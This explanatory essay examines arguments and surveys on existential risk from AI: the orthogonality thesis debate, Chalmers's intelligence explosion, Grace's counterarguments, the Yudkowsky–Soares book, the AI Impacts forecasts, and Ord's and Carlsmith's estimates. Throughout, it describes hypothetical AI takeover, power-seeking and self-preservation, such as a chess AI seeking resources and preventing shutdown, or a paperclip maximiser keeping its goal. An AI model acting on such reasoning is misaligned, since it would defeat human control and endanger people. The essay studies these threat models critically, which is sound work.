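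If "intelligence" means different things in different premises, the argument is invalid. Similarly, banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it does not follow that the banks of the Thames lend money. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and an AI that far exceeded human thinking should also be able to reconsider its goals. The orthogonality thesis would then need substantial new support.

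Müller and Cannon also try reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already plays far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes a threat because it works out that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans to switch it off. To reach that conclusion, the computer has to look beyond chess moves and consider its wider situation, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

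They then ask why an AI with this wider view would never question its goal. In their example, an improved AlphaGo can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider the distinction between these thoughts arbitrary and conclude that there is so far no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage.

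### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability humans have. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. The dispute is over whether it would reflect on its final goal and, if it did, whether it would change that goal.

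Häggström leaves open how often the AI would reflect, which may depend on its design. But he gives a reason to expect that it would rarely change its goal. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

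There are exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI can read a paperclip maximiser's code and makes it an offer. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will make and maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal because it expects this to result in more paperclips.

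Häggström distinguishes considering a claim from believing it when he discusses the thoughts that the Go program supposedly cannot have. A superintelligence could consider any claim that a person can, but its intelligence would keep it from believing that the moon is made of green cheese. The program could also consider the claim "Killing all humans has negative utility." If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and the program will reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program can see that the claim is true and still not care.

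According to Häggström, this reasoning could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold but won't give the combination a probability of zero. Someone who gives it a 20 percent probability, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if it is false and zero if it is true, should put the overall risk at 8 percent.

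Even the figure of zero is optimistic, because if the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, that an AI's goals might drift towards one of several stable end points. The orthogonality thesis implies that almost any goal can be such an end point, while the Tall Order implies that only one can.

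Häggström is right that the same sense of "intelligence" can be used in both premises. One that works is Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An AI with enough of this ability could make plans about more than a game of Go, understand people and perhaps escape their control, and the definition does not specify its goals. Müller and Cannon's objection works only if the AI would reflect on its goals and revise them for the better, which requires a further premise about what moves an agent to act. They discuss an AI that has moral insight but no motivation to follow it, and answer that this possibility raises hard questions of its own and that assuming it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Replacing the thesis with that assumption would change the argument's premises without removing the danger.

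But Häggström's reply works only for an AI that has a definite final goal and judges everything by it. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in assuming such stable goals while defending a theory that says they are possible. He also doubts whether humans have final goals. An AI with muddled or conflicting goals might change them for many reasons, with good or bad results. So the argument also needs evidence about how real AI systems acquire and keep goals, which no definition of intelligence can provide.

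### From possible to probable

Bostrom words the orthogonality thesis cautiously, saying that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with more or less any final goal. Some critics, including people who take AI risk seriously, complain that others defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that an AI's intelligence gives no information about its goals. Since only a tiny fraction of all conceivable goals are compatible with human survival, the strong claim seems to make disaster almost certain. The name makes the two claims easier to confuse, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

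The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that all goals are equally likely. A person of any height can want to play professional basketball, yet professional players are not of average height. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser may be possible although nobody is likely to build one. Developers want systems that are useful to people, and may build many of them for limited tasks, so they don't pick goals at random. On the other hand, their training methods might reliably produce goals that nobody intended, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with either outcome.

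Other premises therefore have to establish how probable catastrophe is. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual ones before criticising them: that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely, that goals that are useful in the short run may be disastrous later, and that a trained system may end up with goals other than the ones its developers intended. These are engineering claims, which evidence can support or undermine. Someone who rejects them all can still accept the orthogonality thesis. Häggström argues only that the risk is above zero. His own estimate, roughly 10 percent over the next hundred years, is based on a separate book.

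### Chalmers's separate steps

Chalmers avoids much of this trouble by arguing separately for each step between three levels he calls "AI" (human level), "AI+" (above every human) and "AI++" (superintelligence). The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The published paper does define them, but nobody has a way to measure whether a machine meets its definition of AI++, which is to be as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse.

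Chalmers gives two main arguments that AI will reach human level. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved like a human would count as human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The step to AI+ depends on how people reach the human level. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning, better versions should soon surpass us. Brain emulation isn't such a method, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expects emulation to help researchers find such a method, but that could take extra time. The probability that AGI leads to superintelligence may therefore depend on which kind of AGI comes first.

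Chalmers's step to AI++ depends on what he calls a *proportionality thesis*, that a more intelligent system is better, by at least the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, progress could level off. In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the compounded gains would total only about 21 percent.

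Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that matter. Better programmers would build still better programmers, and if scientific or strategic ability rises with programming ability, it will grow rapidly too. Whether such a link exists is an open question for each ability. An argument for catastrophe needs the link to hold for abilities such as making weapons or taking over the world, and someone who says only that "intelligence" will explode has assumed the link without arguing for it.

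Chalmers also treats values as a separate question. On Hume's view, a system can have any values, however rational it is, while on Kant's view some values are more rational than others, and an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. The same question divides Häggström from Müller and Cannon, and Chalmers had raised it in print more than a decade before their 2021 exchange. His main argument stops at the arrival of superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on the answer.

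### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning, other terms can shift. Grace outlines the case for catastrophe in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad for people, and the future will therefore probably be bad. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her first objection is that "goal-directed" may change meaning between steps.

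One reason to expect goal-directed AI is that it is useful, since a company would like to give a system an objective and leave it to work out the details. But this requires only a system that tends to achieve the objective. The argument that most goals are dangerous requires a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever best serves its goal and so has a reason to seize any resource that would help, however remote. Grace points out that no physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculations are too demanding. Goal-directedness is instead a matter of degree, ranging from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees.

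Many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of rules, each linking a situation to a movement. It would reliably tidy the house but would not look for strange new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent. If maximisers are hard to use without nasty side effects, which is part of the argument for catastrophe, customers also have a reason to avoid them. Employers, similarly, often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

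*Coherence arguments* say that an inconsistent agent has a reason to fix its inconsistencies and so become more like a maximiser. Grace thinks that these arguments do favour maximisers in particular but don't show how fast any real system would change. An agent might even fail to become more consistent. For example, suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could decide to value oranges and pears equally, and its preferences would still be circular.

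Some of Grace's scenarios from 2022 now look less plausible. In one, most demand is for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output and don't try to achieve anything in the world. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which shows demand for systems that are goal-directed in the modest sense. But an agent that spends a day fixing software need not want to control the world, so the gap Grace identified remains, although more capable agents may narrow it.

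She finds a similar shift in the comparison with human intelligence. People often say that humanity dominates other species because it is more intelligent, so anything more intelligent would dominate humanity. But being more intelligent than any human does not mean being more powerful than humanity, because most human power comes from sharing discoveries and working together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding one more genius would not have cut that to an afternoon.

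This is a good objection to an argument about one AI slightly above the human level. It is much weaker against an argument about large numbers of AI systems working together, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

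### How the arguments changed

The researchers Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo have each observed that the case for worrying about AI has also shifted over time. Older versions, including Bostrom's, centered on a sudden jump in ability that would leave a single AI far ahead of everyone else. Many later versions do without the jump and describe a gradual loss of control to many systems, or start from how developers train today's models. Ngo found several distinct arguments in circulation and noted that a person could accept one and reject the others.

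Joe Carlsmith answers that the core argument has stayed constant: people may build agents more capable than themselves, and if those agents' objectives conflict with human interests, humanity could lose control. That argument is general enough to apply to either a single superintelligence or a population of APS systems, but a probability estimated for one does not apply to the other. For example, a 2014 estimate of the risk from a sudden jump in capability is not an estimate of the risk from a gradual takeover, even if both are labeled "AI risk".

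### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known recent version of the argument appears in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, at least where there is room to improve on humans.

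This definition avoids the fault that Müller and Cannon describe, because it is instrumental from the start. It is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that two minds that are very good at prediction will make similar predictions, but two that are very good at steering may steer toward different outcomes.

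Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that the definition builds the conclusion into the premise. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. This objection would succeed if Yudkowsky and Soares had inferred that anything good at prediction must also steer. But their definition may only limit the book's subject to systems that do both, in which case a pure predictor isn't a superintelligence, however accurate it is. The review also claims that language models only predict and that conventional software does the planning. That describes current systems poorly, since developers now train the models themselves to plan and act.

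The definition is less consistent outside the book's main text. According to MIRI, a superintelligence substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also in the supplement, sets a lower standard for discussing AI's practical impact, which is that AI will eventually surpass humans "on skills of immense practical importance". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book against one of its reviewers, describes the "It" of the book's title as "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". (*Misaligned* means having goals that conflict with what people want.) The substitution check gives a different result for each definition.

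| Meaning of "it" | What "everyone dies" still depends on |
|---|---|
| AI far better than any human at almost all prediction and steering | Its goals conflict with human survival, and it can defeat humanity as a whole |
| AI better than humans at skills of immense practical importance | The same, and the abilities it lacks would not stop it |
| A misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world | It would use that ability and leave nobody alive |

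With the last meaning, the title is close to true by definition, and the question is whether anyone will build such a thing. With the other two, the title is a substantial claim that needs support. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some support, arguing that developers grow AI systems through training and can't fully specify their goals, and that machines can think faster than people and copy themselves, which partly answers Grace's point about individuals and societies. So the check doesn't refute the book, but someone who defends the title with the narrow meaning has not yet defended it with the broad ones.

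Several reviewers focused on the period before superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. In a later exchange over *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier said that humanity might be fine because progress will be gradual, and that the book doesn't address this possibility. A review in Lawfare listed three questions that the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

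In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, who had reviewed the book, objects to its confidence. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and puts himself at the optimistic end with 1 to 10 percent. He says researchers could get help from systems close to AGI, and could gain time by restricting those systems or even making deals with misaligned ones. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all this would be insufficient.

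The disagreement is partly about whether safety work on weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence. It should if the superintelligence resembles the systems just before it. If it differs in ways that matter, methods that worked on those systems might fail on the first system able to take over, when there may be no second chance. Gradual progress makes MacAskill's and Collier's view more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the last step before a system can take over will be small.

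The length of that period also matters. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger intelligence explosion. If superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress beyond automated research, reaching it would take about 2 to 3.3 years at MacAskill's central pace, if that pace lasted. At ten times the current pace, it would take one year.

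Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, though they warn that even ten years would be little time to prepare. Readers who want a date tend to borrow a forecast of AGI. Someone who reads that AGI is likely by 2030 and that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence may conclude that everyone will probably be dead by 2030. MIRI does offer a linking premise, that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. But working out a date from it requires numbers for "probably" and "quickly", and the AGI in the forecast must have the generality that MIRI has in mind.

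The book's claim also assumes that superintelligence is built with present techniques and understanding. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2060 includes futures in which researchers have spent decades learning to control AI, which the claim doesn't cover. Multiplying the forecast probability by a near-certainty of death would count those futures as fatal anyway.

The same confusion can make the book look wrong. Astra's release doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because Astra is not far better than every human at almost everything. But a reader who equates AGI with superintelligence might think it does, since Huang and Brockman said that AGI arrived in September 2026 and everyone is still alive. The release also doesn't show that superintelligence is close, unless there is a separate reason to think that a system like Astra can soon produce a superintelligent one.

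## Surveys of AI researchers and an estimate that drew on them

Readers who want a date for AGI often take one from a survey of AI researchers. The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, the critic of the basic case for catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The paper appeared in a journal two years later, so the forecasts are older than its publication date suggests.

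Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that she had run a fourth round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog had still not listed them by May 2026.

### From answers to dates

The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and got replies from 15 percent. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to a random subset of respondents. One group of 1,714 estimated when HLMI would arrive, and another group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would.

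The wording of the date questions varied too. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half received a set of years and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each. The first half put even odds of HLMI 17 years away and the second half 34 years away, though the format should make no difference. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they gave the two formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

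The team turned each respondent's three answers into a smooth curve showing the probability of the milestone by every future year. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. That year can differ from the date a typical respondent would name. If three people give HLMI a 25, 30 and 95 percent chance of arriving by 2047, the average is 50 percent, although two of the three think it unlikely.

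### Two definitions and a gap of 69 years

The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation counts as automatable once machines on their own could "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

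If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so HLMI entails full automation of labor. These tasks include decisions, such as a surgeon's decisions about what to do next and when to stop, because human workers perform those too. The reverse entailment is weaker because some tasks may belong to no occupation. Full automation could therefore come before HLMI but not after it.

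The respondents instead put HLMI earlier than full automation, giving HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 and full automation a 50 percent chance by 2116. Respondents in both earlier rounds also put HLMI first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
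|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are the preprint's figures. The journal version gives 2136 instead of 2138 for 2016, which changes nothing here.

The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, so full automation should be at least as likely by then. But a straight line between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates for full automation puts its probability at about 15 percent. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. However, the questions were assigned at random, and with groups this large, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of about 70 years in one round, let alone similar gaps in all three.

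### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, they would call the gap a framing effect, meaning the wording changed the answers without changing the question. They also list some real differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A forecaster who expects a world war could consistently give a later date without that assumption, but the war would have to be very likely. If HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047 when science is not disrupted, then the chance of full automation by 2047 is at least half the chance that no disruption occurs. For full automation to have only a 15 percent chance, the chance of no disruption could be at most 30 percent, so AI researchers would have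 to see at least a 70 percent chance of a major disruption to science by 2047.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues draw on their experience testing the questions to suggest two misreadings. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". In that case, 2047 is partly a forecast of when AI will be able to do desk work. Others may have estimated when AI would be adopted across the economy, despite the instruction. A delay as long as the one that followed the electrification of American factories would explain only part of the gap.

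The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones, all close to their own work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest parts of a familiar job may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

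The 2016 results support this explanation. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, but those who also gave a date for the automation of AI researchers put that 109 years away. For North Americans the figures were 74 and about 124 years. A machine that outperforms people at every task could also do an AI researcher's tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Because the answers fail this entailment check even for a single occupation, the word "all" in the definition of full automation can't be the main cause.

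In 2023 the team used a third method, asking some respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this question, like the one about HLMI, did not make respondents think through particular jobs, so we can't tell from the answers whether doing so makes forecasts more accurate or just later.

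One of the dates for narrower tasks fails the same check by a smaller margin. Respondents gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after their date for machines that do every task better than people, although solving such problems is one of those tasks.

### Using either date for AGI

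Anyone who quotes this survey on when AI researchers expect AGI has to choose between 2047, from the HLMI answers, and 2116, from the full-automation answers. The choice changes any calculation that follows. For example, the chance of AGI by 2070 is above 50 percent on the HLMI answers, but the same straight-line estimate gives about 27 percent on the full-automation answers. Multiplying each by the same risk of catastrophe would give results that differ by a factor of about two, although both use the same survey and supposedly the same milestone.

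Because the definitions are so close and the questions were assigned at random, the two sets of answers are better treated as two measurements of nearly the same belief. Picking whichever date suits one's argument is the worst option. Averaging the answers gives a chance of roughly one in three by 2047. The average has no special authority, but it shows how much of the confidence in a figure like "50 percent by 2047" depends on the wording of the question.

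Both milestones are also more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues' Competent level covers only cognitive tasks, and a system at that level could fail at plumbing and cost more than a human worker. It would then be neither HLMI nor full automation. So if the respondents were right about HLMI, even 2047 should be late for Competent AGI.

The surveys also distinguished HLMI from superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 and 60 percent. Müller and Bostrom had earlier got 10 and 75 percent from a much lower starting point, since their HLMI only had to match a typical person in most professions. The later respondents were no more confident, even though a higher starting point might be expected to leave less progress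 to make.

### What happened to the definitions in retelling

The two meanings of HLMI are easy to confuse because the second was adapted from the first. Müller and Bostrom defined it as AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. For their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues made the definition stricter, requiring AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They pointed out that, other things being equal, surveys using the weaker definition should produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents did give an earlier median date, 2040 compared with 2061, though they were different people surveyed a few years before.

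The RAND report uses both meanings. Its summary gives the stricter one, which is correct for the 2023 survey, but in the chapter on forecasting methods Sarma and colleagues attach the weaker one to the survey's dates. A reader of that chapter would conclude that AI researchers expect machines to match a typical worker in most professions only by 2047. The respondents were forecasting something much harder, so that date is too late for the target the chapter names. The size of the error can't be calculated from the survey because it contains no forecast of the weaker target.

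The summary also changes the definition of full automation, in the opposite direction. It says full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", whereas the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Together the two changes make the 69-year gap look reasonable, because machines that match typical workers in most professions could easily arrive decades before machines replace everyone in the economy. Under the survey's own definitions the milestones are not that far apart, which makes the gap a puzzle that a reader of the RAND report could miss.

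Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of their first drafts, and that human reviewers had to correct passages that "conflated distinct concepts". The error may have arisen that way, but people make similar errors without language models. In its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours defines the survey's HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans. The survey's definition has "and" instead of "or". Under the charity's wording, a machine that did every task worse than humans but cost less would qualify. That target is easier to reach than the one respondents were asked about, so the survey's date is again too late for it.

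### The questions about extinction

The 2023 respondents also estimated the chance of a disaster. Nearly all of them first assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years.

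| What respondents estimated | Number of respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

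Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. Another is a war fought with AI weapons that work as their owners intend. The question about control is therefore narrower than the question about AI advances, and the probability given in response cannot coherently be higher. Yet the median answer to the control question is twice as high, and the mean is 3.2 percentage points higher.

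Different people answered the two questions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in their answers. Based on the spread of answers in the preprint, if both groups held the same average view, their means would typically differ by about 1.2 points because of sampling, and a difference of 3.2 points or more would arise in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round showed the same pattern, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 percent, although its groups were too small for that result to be convincing by itself.

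The doubled median exaggerates the inconsistency. In 2023, 51 percent of those asked about control gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of those asked about AI advances in general. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. The means measure the inconsistency better, and they suggest that the narrower wording raised estimates by about a fifth.

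People can find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The question about control describes a mechanism, while the broader question leaves respondents to think of one. Adding "within the next 100 years" also narrows the event, but in that case the mean fell, as it should, to 14.4 percent.

The answers to the broad question and the one about HLMI are also hard to reconcile, even though the same people answered both. Their mean estimates were 16.2 percent for the broad question and 9 percent for the one that assumed HLMI. Taken literally, these means imply that AI is less dangerous if HLMI arrives than if it doesn't. Suppose HLMI has an 80 percent chance of ever existing. A 9 percent risk in those futures contributes 7.2 percentage points to the total. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20 percent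 of futures without HLMI, so weaker AI would have to cause a catastrophe in 45 percent of them.

Hardly anyone believes that. The format is a likelier cause, since respondents who must divide 100 percent among five outcomes have less left for the worst one. Some may also have counted a comfortable life under machine rule as merely "bad". In that case, the two questions differed in outcome as well as in condition. Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind when they read "extremely bad", but the means leave room for doubt.

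Only the question in the first row of the table assumes HLMI, so only that row's risk is suitable for multiplying by a forecast of HLMI. The other rows already allow for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. Multiplying the 16.2 percent by a 50 percent chance of HLMI would count that possibility twice.

The answers are also weak evidence of what researchers believe about literal extinction. Grace defends the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar. The finding holds even among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, so a high response rate among worried specialists can't explain it. But she adds that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the share is low. A headline that puts researchers' "risk of extinction" at 5 percent therefore probably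 overstates how likely they think extinction is.

### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, the highest figure for any single risk in the book. Ord reached this figure by multiplying two probabilities. The first was about an even chance that AI agents would outperform humans at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. The second, which he gave in an interview the same year, was about a one in five chance that humanity would fail to stay in charge of its future if such AI arrived.

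The survey evidence for the first step came from the 2016 round, which Joe Carlsmith also cited for his own estimate. Ord reported that the survey's 50 percent date for HLMI was 2061. He also warned in an endnote that the answers might be unstable, because respondents asked about occupations instead of tasks gave 2138, a difference that few people who quote the survey mention.

Ord's even chance by about 2120 is lower than the HLMI answers suggest, since they reached 50 percent by 2061 and would have kept rising. It is close to the answers on full automation, which come to about 43 percent by 2120 on a straight-line estimate. If the HLMI answers reached, say, 70 percent by then, Ord's method would give 14 percent using HLMI and about 9 percent using full automation. His own figure lies between these, and he thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the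 choice of definition matters little here.

The substitution check reveals a larger difference. HLMI exists when machines can do every task, so a large collection of specialised machines would qualify even if none had goals of its own, whereas Ord's risk comes from *agents* that might take control of the future. The 2023 respondents did not treat the two as the same. When asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, they gave a median answer below even odds only for "take actions to attain power".

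Whether this makes Ord's estimate too high depends on what the one in five is conditional on. If it is the risk given HLMI of any kind, it already includes the possibility that HLMI is a harmless collection of tools, and the multiplication is correct. If it is the risk given powerful agents, the calculation also needs a bridge probability, the chance that HLMI brings such agents within the century. If that chance is 80 percent and there is no risk without such agents, Ord's one in ten falls to 8 percent.

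In the interview, Ord described the target as something more intelligent than humanity, which could mean more than outperforming individual workers. The 2016 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI. Multiplying by that chance would halve the estimate to 5 percent. This is probably too low, because HLMI that arrived early in the century would leave more than thirty years for AI to become vastly better than humans, and because HLMI itself might be dangerous. On any of these readings, the target changes only a little, which makes the estimate at most twice as high as it should be.

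The survey supports only the first of Ord's two steps. Its respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5 percent, assuming HLMI, and half of that is 2.5 percent. The rest of Ord's one in ten reflects his own judgement that it will be hard to give such systems the right goals. He argued for that judgement at length and did not present it as a survey result, but calling the estimate "based on expert surveys" overstates the surveys' role.

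People who quote the estimate can easily leave out two other features. The 10 percent covers existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction. It also accounts for the efforts Ord expected people to make to reduce the danger, so an estimate of the risk if nobody works on AI safety would be higher.

Ord's 2024 essay *The Precipice Revisited* discusses what had changed in AI since the book, such as the race between companies and the shift from game-playing agents to language models trained on human writing, but it does not recalculate the probability. Survey forecasts have moved earlier since the book. In the 2023 survey, even the later milestone, full automation, reaches 50 percent by 2116, so both sets of answers now support about an even chance or higher by 2120. For anyone who still accepts Ord's one in five, that gives a risk of at least 10 percent.

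## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Ord reached one in ten by multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, addressed a similar question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by giving probabilities to six premises. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

The first premise is about a kind of system that he defined for the purpose. An APS system has three properties:

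- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

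AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A program that writes a business plan on request but doesn't use it to choose its own actions isn't an agentic planner. Several smaller systems working together can count as one APS system.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
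| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
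| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

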